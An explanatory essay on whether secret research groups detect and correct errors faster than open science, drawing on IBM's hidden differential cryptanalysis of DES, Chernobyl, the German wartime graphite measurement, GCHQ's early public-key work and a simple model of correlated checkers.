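# Do closed research communities find their errors faster or slower than open science?

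## What it means to find an error, and what secrecy can change

Some researchers work in secret, for intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories or companies, while others publish what they find so that anyone can criticise it. It is hard to tell from history which group catches mistakes sooner. By 1974 a team at IBM knew a powerful method of breaking codes. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, IBM kept the method secret for about 16 years, until outsiders worked it out and published it. By the end of 1983 Soviet reactor designers knew that the emergency shutdown of one reactor type could briefly raise its power. Nobody had corrected the fault or restricted how operators ran the plants by April 1986, when a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl.

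In both cases the insiders knew first. Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) how the team used its secret knowledge to strengthen the cipher. At Chernobyl, early knowledge changed nothing, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. So the answer depends a good deal on what "finding" an error means and on the point at which secrecy gets in the way.

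### Degrees of closure

A closed community is a research group that must keep its results, data and methods from outsiders because of a law, a contract or company policy. Open science is research published in enough detail for any qualified outsider to check it. Most research falls between the two.

Classification is a government's decision to restrict information because its release could harm national security. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only the intended reader, who has a secret number called the key, can unscramble it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that came out of IBM's work and became a US standard in 1977, uses a 56-bit key to turn each 64-bit block of readable text, called plaintext, into 64 bits of ciphertext. Cryptanalysis is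 the search for ways to break a cipher.

The most closed work is compartmented, meaning that even cleared staff see only what their own task requires. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a study of US practice focused mainly on the Department of Energy, describes how this rule can stop a scientist from fully discussing a problem with a colleague in the same organisation who holds the same clearance. Other classified work circulates more freely among cleared people. Proprietary research, which a company protects as a trade secret, is less closed still. Quist cites the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel, who found that engineers at rival firms sometimes help each other with technical problems if the help is not crucial and they can expect a favour in return.

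Further along the scale, an owner lets chosen outsiders review the work and report back, under a clearance or a confidentiality agreement. The next step is to publish the results, and the most open is to publish the data too, with the code and materials a stranger would need to redo the analysis. Plenty of academic science is less open than that. Quist mentions geneticists who withhold the data behind their published papers, partly to protect the papers they still hope to write.

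Parts of the same work can also differ in how open they are. The US government published the entire DES algorithm in its official gazette, but the reasons for the design stayed secret, and this led many people to suspect a hidden trap door.

### Four steps

"Finding an error" covers several events that can happen years apart. Detection is when someone notices that a result, design or belief is wrong, and the detection lag is the time between making the error and noticing it. The group then has to accept that the person is right. Correction is complete only when someone has fixed the error and the people who depend on the result know about it. Software security has long divided this process into finer steps. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, separates discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Deployment needs to be a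 separate step because a fix gives no protection until someone installs it.

Secrecy need not push all of these in the same direction. It makes errors harder to notice in one obvious way, because fewer people can look for them. Quist notes that a classified report may reach only a handful of reviewers, possibly none with the right expertise. But Quist also grants that the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was excellent despite being secret and heavily compartmented. Quist attributes this to its staff, which included most of the world's experts in the field and so left few outside to consult.

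Secrecy could speed up or slow down both acceptance and repair. A closed organisation has someone in charge who can settle an argument and order a fix within a day, whereas no one can order the scientists in a field to change their minds. But the person in charge can also decide to do nothing, and then no outsider is in a position to complain. The Soviet designers had noticed the flaw in their design, accepted that it existed and even told the power stations about it, but they stalled on the repair.

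Secrecy does the most predictable damage at the last step, telling people about the error, because that is what it forbids. During the Second World War, German physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and so gave up on graphite as a material for controlling a chain reaction. American scientists had the correct figure and withheld it. Quist recounts that the German error stood until the end of the war. In that case the damage was intended, but when a company or an agency hides a finding from its enemies, it also hides it from everyone else who is making the same mistake.

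### A simple model of the wait

The first step lends itself to some arithmetic. Suppose that N people are checking a piece of work and that each has the same chance p of finding a particular error in any given month. If they search independently, the group as a whole finds it at a rate of about Np per month, and the expected detection lag is roughly

$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{1}{Np}\ \text{months}.$$

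Twenty insiders who each find the error at a rate of p = 0.02 a month have a combined rate of 0.4 a month, so they need 2.5 months on average. Suppose they publish the same work to 1,000 equally able outsiders, but only 1% check it because most have work of their own. Those ten people need 5 months on average, so the closed group is twice as fast despite having 20 potential checkers instead of 1,000.

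People can easily forget that 1% when they praise openness. Hardwicke, in slides on what psychology has learned from its reforms, warned that "transparency doesn't guarantee credibility", because somebody has to use it. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argued that without replication attempts false findings stay in circulation, and that in several fields these unchallenged fallacies may make up most of the evidence.

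But the calculation also flatters the insiders. They have probably trained in the same places and work from the same data, and if one of them overlooks something the rest may well overlook it for the same reason. A common way to allow for this is to replace N by an effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r},$$

where r is the average correlation between two checkers: 0 if one person's success has no bearing on another's, 1 if they always find or miss an error together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out the derivation, the average of N correlated judgements, each with variance v, has variance v[1+(N−1)r]/N. The effective number is the number of independent judgements whose average would be equally precise.

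The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large N grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings for sources with correlated errors and called them "remarkably low". *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1 is worth about ten independent voters.

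For the 20 insiders, r = 0.5 gives an effective number of 1.9 and a wait of about 26 months. Hiring more people of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 2 and the wait can't drop below 25 months. The insiders lose their lead over ten independent outsiders at a much lower r, once it passes 1/19, or about 0.05.

| Group (p = 0.02 throughout) | People looking | Correlation r | Effective number | Expected wait |
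|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders, independent | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2.5 months |
| 1,000 outsiders, 1% look | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 months |
| 1,000 outsiders, 1% look, some shared assumptions | 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 outsiders, 0.2% look | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25 months |
| 20 insiders, strongly shared assumptions | 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 26 months |

These figures are illustrative and describe no real laboratory. The last row is especially rough, because a rule about the precision of averages is only a rough guide to how long a group waits for its first success. If the 20 insiders think as one person in half of all months and search independently in the other half, the correlation between any two of them is still 0.5, but the expected wait is a little under six months. *The Phases of Hierarchy* contains a similar warning about majority votes, where a group like this keeps gaining from new members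 even though its effective number has reached its ceiling. The wait can also be far longer than 26 months. If the whole group permanently shares a blind spot, nobody in it will ever find an error that lies there. The direction of the effect therefore holds, but its size depends on exactly how people's assumptions overlap.

The correlation between checkers' errors, r, is easier to measure for machines than for secret laboratories. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges (language models, some of them the same model with a different prompt) decide which of two answers was better, and compared their mistakes. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from three different companies were much more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent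 to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number does not predict how often a majority will be right. Still, their result shows that checkers with separate employers are not necessarily independent. The errors of outsiders who all learned from the same textbooks are also correlated.

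### Where the positions part

People who think open criticism is fastest assume a large N and a small r. Others think an expert closed group can be ahead because of a high p, the skill and effort of each checker. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that software inspections catch a median of 30% of defects, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. When p varies that much, a few very good readers can find more errors than a crowd. A third group accepts secrecy and tries to lower r within it by setting up rival teams with reasons to disagree.

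What do extra checkers really add? In *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014), a computer model of software teams, the best size for an inspection was two to four people once effort counted, and beyond seven the team found hardly any more defects, because its members kept finding the same ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, got a very different picture from 35 bug bounty programs, in which organisations pay strangers for reporting security flaws. There the number of bugs grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, so that doubling the crowd went with a little more than double the finds, even though each researcher found only a limited number. Their explanation is that every newcomer brings a somewhat different set of skills and habits, which in the terms of the model means a low r. (Some of the effect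 may run the other way, if programs with many bugs to find attract more people.)

In the same data, however, the rate of discovery fell with time t since a program's launch, roughly as t^−0.4, so the rate in the tenth month was about 40% of the rate in the first. Each new program also drew attention away from the existing ones. The fraction of outsiders who look for errors varies, and an old result that everybody already relies on may get very little attention.

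Real-world tests also find errors, and they are often the best check. A bomb that fails to go off in a test shows that its designers made a mistake, however much they have in common, and if the test comes a week after the design, it hardly matters how many people read the drawings. When the test comes late, only readers can find the error before then. Quist describes how the British navy, choosing in secret in 1912 and 1913, picked an inferior system for aiming its ships' guns and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. How soon work is tested is therefore separate from how many people check it, and closed groups differ greatly in how soon they test theirs.

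Secrecy can reduce N by excluding outsiders, and compartmentalization can reduce it further by limiting what insiders may see. If only four of the 20 insiders may see the part of the design that contains the error, the wait rises from 2.5 months to 12.5. Compartmentalization can also keep a finding from reaching other teams, so the next team may make the same mistake.

The model also assumes that whoever finds the error says so, and that the group wants to hear it. Even open science does not always meet these assumptions. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on a project about researchers who had lost confidence in their own published findings. According to an account of the project on the website Social Science Space, such losses of confidence seem to be common, but researchers rarely report them. More than half of the respondents did not feel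 sure enough to do anything, almost half thought a public statement unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and many worried about their co-authors' feelings. These researchers had no secrecy rules to break and little money at stake. An employee who doubts the company's only product has much more to lose by speaking, and a manager who would rather not know can stop anyone else from checking.

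## The case that open criticism finds errors fastest

Supporters of open science think it has an answer to both of these people. It rewards researchers for showing their work to strangers, and it lets no manager stop those strangers from looking. The classic account of the rewards is Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Merton, an American sociologist, described four norms that scientists feel bound by and enforce on each other through praise and blame.

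### Merton's norms and the people who doubted them

Merton called the norm of sharing results "communism", meaning common ownership. Scientists have almost no right over a discovery except credit for it, and they must publish to get that credit. Ambition therefore leads them to publish their work, where rivals can attack it. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this norm. He even faulted Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries from other scientists, for misplaced modesty.

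Universalism means judging a claim by the same standards whoever makes it, so a sound objection counts even when it comes from a student or a foreigner. When the Royal Society wanted to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who did early work on population statistics, Charles II told it to admit any more tradesmen like him it could find.

Merton attributed the near absence of fraud in science to colleagues who can check each other's results. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and disinterestedness does not require them to be unselfish. Scientists answer to other experts, whereas doctors and lawyers mostly serve clients who cannot judge their work. Merton expected more abuse wherever scientists address laypeople. He had racial pseudo-science in mind, but a secret weapons project is in a similar position when it reports mainly to generals and budget committees.

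Organized skepticism is the duty to suspend judgement and test every claim against logic and evidence, including claims that churches, governments or businesses would rather not have questioned. It is "organized" because the whole community expects it of its members, whatever their temperament.

These norms better explain why scientists publish than why anyone checks what they publish. Credit goes to whoever is first, so a scientist who spends a year confirming someone else's result earns little of it, which is one reason to expect few outsiders to check. Merton also had no measurements of how fast scientists correct errors. Few frauds would be known under either good policing or very little policing.

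Later sociologists doubted that scientists follow the norms. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that they also respected the opposite behaviour, such as stubborn attachment to one's own theory and keeping results from competitors. Mitroff thought this could be useful, since a good idea sometimes needs a defender who won't give up when a neutral judge would. Michael Mulkay suggested that the norms are more a vocabulary scientists use to justify themselves, especially to the public, than a set of rules.

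This weakens Merton's picture of scientists more than the argument for openness. If scientists are stubborn partisans, it matters even more that their rivals can examine the evidence and that nobody can silence them. Academic secretiveness also differs from official secrecy. Edward Shils, a sociologist who wrote about American security policy in the 1950s, defined secrecy as compulsory withholding backed by penalties. Unlike a scientist with a security clearance, a moon scientist who withholds data can decide to release it the next week.

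### Kantrowitz on secret projects

In his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secrecy slows military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, though he did not object to hiding the positions of submarines. He had experience of defence research, and his laboratory work had helped to keep missile warheads from burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere.

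His most useful idea is to distinguish two kinds of error. People can correct an "ordinary" error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but powerful people want to keep a "cherished" error for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In the essay, secret projects have trouble with cherished errors, as when an engineer comes to believe that the whole design won't work. The essay doesn't imply that they are especially bad at correcting ordinary errors, such as a slip in a calculation.

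When an engineer doubts the design of an open project, outside scientists can raise the same doubt in journals and at meetings, and the project's leaders have to respond. In a secret project, outsiders don't know enough to point out the flaw, and the engineer isn't allowed to ask them for support. The engineer can appeal only to superiors, whose budget may depend on the design. The two sides will argue in scientific language, but Kantrowitz expected the side with more political strength to win. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor whom the hierarchy ignores would normally win over outsiders first. Kantrowitz thought these problems mattered most in projects that attempt large advances, which involve many wrong turns.

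This argument is mainly about acceptance, one of the four steps from error to correction. A junior member of a closed group may notice an error quite early in an idea the group is attached to, and the group may still take years to act on it.

Kantrowitz also argued that the damage from secrecy grows. The leaders of an expensive programme are always looking for allies, and a technical choice may decide whether money goes to Ohio or to Texas. Admitting a weakness may cost them part of the budget. When people see colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and get away with it, they start doing the same. He pointed to a 1982 order in which President Reagan forbade officials to use classification to conceal inefficiency or administrative error. He read the list of forbidden uses as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts, and he doubted that the order would stop anyone.

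Such habits take time to spread, and he used this to explain the success of secret research in the Second World War. The wartime laboratories were new and recruited people whose standards of behaviour might not tolerate using secrecy to get ahead. For a short time, such a group can have the benefits of secrecy without the corruption. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

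Quist's explanation, that the Manhattan Project had most of the experts, implies that a secret laboratory gets worse when expertise grows outside it, whereas Kantrowitz's implies that it gets worse with age even if it keeps the best people. Both could have happened to American weapons research after 1945, so it is hard to tell from its history which explanation is right.

Kantrowitz offered very little evidence for the decay. In Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a magazine profile, he admitted this and said he would like to know the history of secrecy better so that he could make a better case. The NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the large defence contractors have all done secret technical work for decades, and they did not obviously get worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. That is also weak evidence, since larger budgets could have hidden a decline and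 outsiders hear about only some of the failures, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims a trend. Whether the decay is real matters for policy because a government can accept a constant harm from secrecy indefinitely if the benefits outweigh it, but if the harm keeps growing, the government should eventually open up even though secrecy once served it well.

Private companies are a harder problem for the argument. Most of them develop new products in secret, but they don't generally fail in the way Kantrowitz said secret projects fail. This is probably because of competition. A company that clings to a bad design soon finds that customers don't want it, and may go out of business. A missile defence system, by contrast, may go untested for decades because no attack comes. So secrecy probably protects cherished errors only when nothing else is likely to expose them soon, a condition Kantrowitz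 did not state.

Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on codes, partly because it could show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that Inman must then expect those countries' secret services to miss things that a handful of mathematicians would find in the open, in which case the NSA might miss things too. The argument is clever but gives limited support for openness, because Inman may have thought the other services were weaker than the NSA. And when Kantrowitz made it, mathematicians working in the open were still about a year away from publishing the codebreaking method that IBM had kept secret since the 1970s.

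As a modest remedy, he wanted governments to pay for cheap unclassified research alongside the secret programmes, done by academics with no access to the secrets. For missile defence, they would study the basic science of telling a warhead from a decoy, while the designs of actual decoys stayed classified. This could expose a mistaken assumption that many secret projects share, but it would do little about a mistake in one secret design, which the academics would never see.

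### Projects that outsiders might have stopped

In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of physics Galison (2004) supplied some of the examples that Kantrowitz lacked. He estimated that the classified literature is several times larger than the open one, and wrote that the United States had spent billions of dollars on projects that could not have survived open international review. He named the atomic airplane and the X-ray laser, which in his view rested on "a doomed set of assumptions about science and technology". He also listed a $3.9 billion missile programme and the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, on which the government spent about $2.7 billion without getting a workable plane.

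Galison's list shows that secret projects can keep failing expensively, and hostile outsiders would plausibly have ended some of them sooner. But he does not compare them with open projects, and governments have also wasted a great deal of money in public. Estimating how many years of failure the secrecy added would require similar projects that differed mainly in being open.

Classified scientists have also rebuilt parts of the open system. Peter Westwick, a historian of the postwar US national laboratories, described a classified community with its own conferences and journals. Scientists in it could get criticism from cleared colleagues at other laboratories, which weakens the claim that under secrecy, scientists can appeal only to their superiors. But this system still excludes everyone without a clearance, and it works only as far as the rules let laboratories read each other's results.

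### Bothe's graphite

The German reactor project of the Second World War had no such journals, and supporters of openness often cite it. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The German physicists considered graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which only a plant in Norway produced on any scale. They expressed absorption as a cross section, given here in millibarns (mb), and a higher number means that the material absorbs more neutrons. Werner Heisenberg had estimated 3 mb for carbon. A colleague, Karl-Heinz Höcker, calculated that the neutrons would stop multiplying at 7.8 mb.

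Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed what happened next from the secret reports. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere of Siemens graphite 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle, and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. Heisenberg's figures implied 61 cm, and they found 36. The absorption follows from

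$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2},$$

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σ_s is the scattering cross section, a measure of how often neutrons bounce off carbon. The result was 9.2 mb.

Bothe and Jensen then tested whether the carbon or some impurity caused the discrepancy. They burned 3.6 kg of the graphite and tested the 3.3 g of ash that remained. If impurities explained the whole discrepancy, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7%. They concluded that carbon itself had an absorption cross section of about 7.5 millibarns and would hardly work as a moderator.

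The missing absorber was boron, which had escaped as a gas while the graphite burned. Bothe had considered that something might be lost, but reasonably ruled it out because the graphite had already been through a furnace at about 2,400°C, and anything still in it ought to survive a much cooler fire. Another German physicist had earlier tested a sample of graphite and found no boron.

Another member of the project found the error within three months. On 18 April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that the Siemens graphite did contain boron, perhaps enough to explain the discrepancy, and suggested that some of the boron had escaped as boron monoxide during the burning. But Hanle sent the report to the Army, which passed reports on only to people it thought needed them. As far as Park and colleagues can tell, Bothe never learned of the result directly.

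American physicists ran into the same puzzle in the same month as Bothe. In January 1941, Enrico Fermi burned some graphite at Columbia University, and the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as he expected from a chemical company's boron measurement. His colleague Leo Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour. The company's physicist, Herbert MacPherson, thought such a loss would be small, much as Bothe did. Each side therefore had somebody with roughly the right explanation and somebody who dismissed it. If both sides had been publishing, Szilard and Hanle could have supported each other's explanations.

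American nuclear physicists had begun to withhold their work on fission. The result that would most obviously have cast doubt on Bothe's was from April 1940, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section at 3.0 mb. This was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think it was almost certainly a fluke, because the graphite was too impure to give such a low figure. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 mb.

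| Material | Wartime figure (mb) | With modern cross sections (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary National Carbon graphite, US | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, US | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Purified graphite for the first Chicago reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe, 1941); 3.0 and 4.9 (Fermi's group, 1940 and 1942) | 3.2 |

The open literature caused all the wartime absorption figures for graphite to be too high. Both sides used a scattering value of about 4 barns from a paper a Columbia group had published in 1935. They kept using it even after a Cambridge group published 4.8, which is much closer to the modern value of 4.9. The formula for absorption divides by the scattering value, so their absorption figures came out about a fifth too high. Bothe eventually averaged the two published values. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had done so in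 1941, and had known about Hanle's boron finding, he would have got 5.0 mb for carbon, almost exactly the later American figure.

Heisenberg said after the war that Bothe's faulty experiment had turned the Germans away from graphite, and he blamed the error on air between the blocks. The Nuclear Museum's biography of Bothe still says that his results misled his colleagues. Galison goes further and attributes the German struggle to use heavy water to the American publishing ban.

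Park and colleagues reject most of this. Even 1% air would have raised the measured absorption to nearly 18 mb, so there can't have been much. More importantly, the Siemens graphite really was too impure. Its absorption came out at 7.7 mb, barely under Höcker's limit, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. In its February 1942 review, the Army mentioned the boron and granted that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had reported. It ruled out graphite anyway, because nobody in Germany could make a purer kind in quantity. The Americans got theirs partly by luck, by finding an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and partly by taking over a manufacturer's production under the highest wartime priority.

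Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also think that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. They date the Army's decision to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's measurement of the diffusion length, but write that the Army based its decision on that measurement. These claims can't both be true. They also call the measurement "absolutely correct", which seems too generous because Bothe measured the diffusion length well but drew the wrong conclusion about carbon from it.

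Some evidence points the other way. A former Siemens director wrote to Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied purer graphite at any time if asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which removes metals but not boron. If they are right, the mistake probably did not prevent Germany from building a reactor, and the story is poor evidence that American secrecy made a difference.

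The graphite error is better evidence of what secrecy did inside the German project. Hanle had found its main cause by the spring of 1941, and the Army knew of it within a year, although in Quist's version the error stood until the end of the war. When Bothe published the measurement in September 1944, he still described boron as a small possibility, more than three years after a colleague had found it in his graphite.

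## The case that expert closed groups can be ahead

Supporters of closed research have better examples than the German army, which knew about the boron in Bothe's graphite and apparently never told him. Most of these examples come from cryptography, where government experts have several times known things that academics published only years later. But a secret group can discover things before outsiders do without being any quicker to notice and fix its own mistakes. IBM's secret codebreaking method and the British invention of public-key cryptography are mainly evidence about discovery. The best evidence about fixing mistakes is the NSA's repair of the hash function SHA-0.

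### How differential cryptanalysis works

The method that IBM kept secret is called differential cryptanalysis. Understanding it requires a rough picture of DES, which splits each 64-bit block into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. In each round, DES combines one half with 48 bits from the key using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The result passes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. DES then shuffles the output, XORs it with the other half, and swaps the halves.

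Anyone who tries to follow a single message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. The trick is to encrypt two messages and follow only the difference between them. If a and b are the two inputs and k is the key bits, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The key has dropped out. The attacker knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ without knowing either input.

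The S-box then produces two outputs, and some differences between them are more likely than others. Each input difference fits 32 pairs of inputs, and there are 16 possible output differences, so if all were equally common, each would occur for two pairs. Coppersmith gives an example from the first S-box of DES. When the inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the output differences ever occur. One of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses it is right a quarter of the time.

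The attacker chains such bets, one per round, to predict how the difference will develop through most of the cipher. The chance that a pair of messages follows the whole prediction is roughly the product of the separate chances, which is tiny, so the attacker has to get a machine that holds the key to encrypt an enormous number of chosen messages. Occasionally a pair's ciphertexts differ exactly as predicted, which means the pair probably followed the whole path.

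Such a pair reveals part of the key. The ciphertext shows what went into the last round before the key was added. Suppose the difference at one S-box in that round was 110100 going in and 0010 coming out. Only 16 of the 64 possible inputs (the eight pairs) produce that result, so only 16 of the 64 possible values remain for the six key bits added there. Other pairs rule out other values, and eventually the right one stands out, even if some of the pairs were false alarms.

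### How IBM prepared DES for the attack

IBM's designers could not make the attacker's guesses hopeless, so they made sure that any prediction would need many of them. The attacker has to guess only at S-boxes whose two inputs differ, which Coppersmith calls active. One design rule limited each output difference to at most eight of the 32 pairs, so a guess at an active S-box has at most a one in four chance of being right. Other rules made differences spread. If two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the shuffle carries the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round. With one exception, these rules force an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, or about 26 over the 16 rounds. The chance of getting 26 guesses right at one in four each is less than one in 10^15.

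The exception is a pattern with three neighbouring S-boxes active in every second round and none in between. The team knew about it and added a rule to weaken it. In the finished cipher, the best version of the pattern gets through an active round with a chance of

$$\frac{7}{32}\times\frac{4}{32}\times\frac{5}{32}=\frac{35}{8192}\approx\frac{1}{234}.$$

Two Israeli cryptographers, Biham and Shamir, used this pattern when they rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reported an attack on the full cipher. The attack needs the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, six of them active, which happens about once in 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, tries. They estimated that the attack would take about that many chosen messages, which at eight bytes each is over a million gigabytes. Trying every key takes up to 7.2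 × 10^16 encryptions, but the attacker can do those on their own computers without help from the target.

Biham and Shamir also found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They could break an eight-round version in two minutes on a personal computer. Their method also worked against versions of several newer ciphers, including FEAL, whose designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. IBM's closed group was clearly ahead, since it had protected DES in 1974 against an attack that other designers still didn't know about in the late 1980s. The secrecy harmed FEAL's designers and users, because IBM or the NSA could have warned them and did not.

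### What IBM found and what the NSA already knew

It is less clear who held this lead. Coppersmith wrote that the IBM team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack", but he did not say how the team came to know it. When Biham and Shamir asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES the team knew of, he refused to answer.

The NSA was closely involved by then and had given a security clearance to Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's design group. NIST, the US standards agency that issued the cipher, reports in its retrospective *Data Encryption Standard* that Tuchman told a public workshop he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. IBM had also explained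 that the NSA's tests of the algorithm had revealed sensitive information, which the agency asked the company not to discuss.

IBM may have found the attack by itself and the NSA recognised it, or the NSA's tests may have pointed IBM towards it. Either way, the NSA probably knew of the attack already, because Coppersmith explained the silence by saying that publication would weaken a lead the United States "enjoyed" over other countries. This inference depends heavily on the word "enjoyed". But if the tip did come from the NSA, IBM fixed its tables because a second group of experts had checked them, so the checking deserves as much credit as the secrecy.

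Outsiders complained most about the short key but had no power to change it, and it turned out to be what broke DES in practice. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford estimated in 1977 that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, spent about $130,000 on a machine that took 4.5 days on average to find a key. The insiders had chosen the short key deliberately. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a smaller key was enough. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be secure for at least five to ten years, and it was.

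### The attack IBM had not prepared for

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, found another attack, called linear cryptanalysis. It relies on sums of message bits, ciphertext bits and key bits that come out as 0 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. An attacker learns almost nothing from one message, but can use the imbalance over a huge number of messages to work out the key bits in the sum.

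IBM guarded against part of this with a rule that no single output bit of an S-box could be close to a sum of input bits. The rule did not cover sums of several output bits, for which the tables are much less even. In the fifth S-box, the sum of all four output bits equals one particular input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where 32 would be ideal. Adi Shamir pointed out this oddity in 1985, but Matsui was the first to publish a way to break the full cipher with it.

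Coppersmith recalled that the design criteria had not included a stronger rule covering such sums, and he granted that such a rule would have made DES more resistant. Matsui's attack needs about a tenth as much text as Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker can use whatever messages the target happens to send. Coppersmith still considered Matsui's attack harder in practice than trying every key.

So the IBM team, which was some 16 years ahead on one attack, seems to have missed a close relative of it, linear cryptanalysis. Matsui, an outsider, found the second attack about three years after the first became public. The NSA may have known about linear cryptanalysis and not told IBM. The IBM team very likely didn't know, since it would then have had every reason to adopt the stronger rule. Experts can be excellent at finding the errors they know how to look for but no better than anyone else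 at finding others. Matsui could look for other weaknesses in DES because the cipher was public, whereas the NSA's later cipher, Skipjack, was secret for years.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's counterpart to the NSA, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), had a lead of a different kind. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, and armed forces spent a great deal of money delivering keys safely. In his memoir *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis of GCHQ recalled that this had seemed obviously unavoidable to everyone, including him. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone laboratories report, which proposed that the receiver of a phone call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract the noise, which only the receiver knew. No shared secret was necessary because the receiver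 took part in the scrambling.

*The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) showed that the same thing was possible in principle for written messages, using lookup tables far too large to build. Ellis's colleagues looked for a practical version for more than three years. They found flaws in several proposals, and some suspected the whole idea was impossible.

Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, heard about the problem some six weeks after joining GCHQ in September 1973 and solved it the same day. The method in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relies on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers and hard to recover them from the product. The receiver picks primes P and Q and announces N = PQ. The sender raises the message M to the power N and transmits the remainder after division by N:

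$$C = M^N \bmod N.$$

The receiver, who knows P and Q, can work out a number d for which dN leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P−1)(Q−1). Raising C to the power d then brings back M. With the toy primes 3 and 5, N is 15 and d is 7. The message 2 becomes 8, because 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 15, and 8^7 leaves a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper who sees 15 and 8 has to factor 15 to recover the message, and factoring N is hopeless when it has hundreds of digits. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a slightly more general version in 1977, which became famous as RSA.

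| Idea | Report inside GCHQ | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Two strangers agreeing on a key | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

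These dates seem reliable, although GCHQ revealed the work only in 1997. The agency later released scans of the reports by Ellis and Cocks. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange compared the scans with the retyped copies and found only small differences. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

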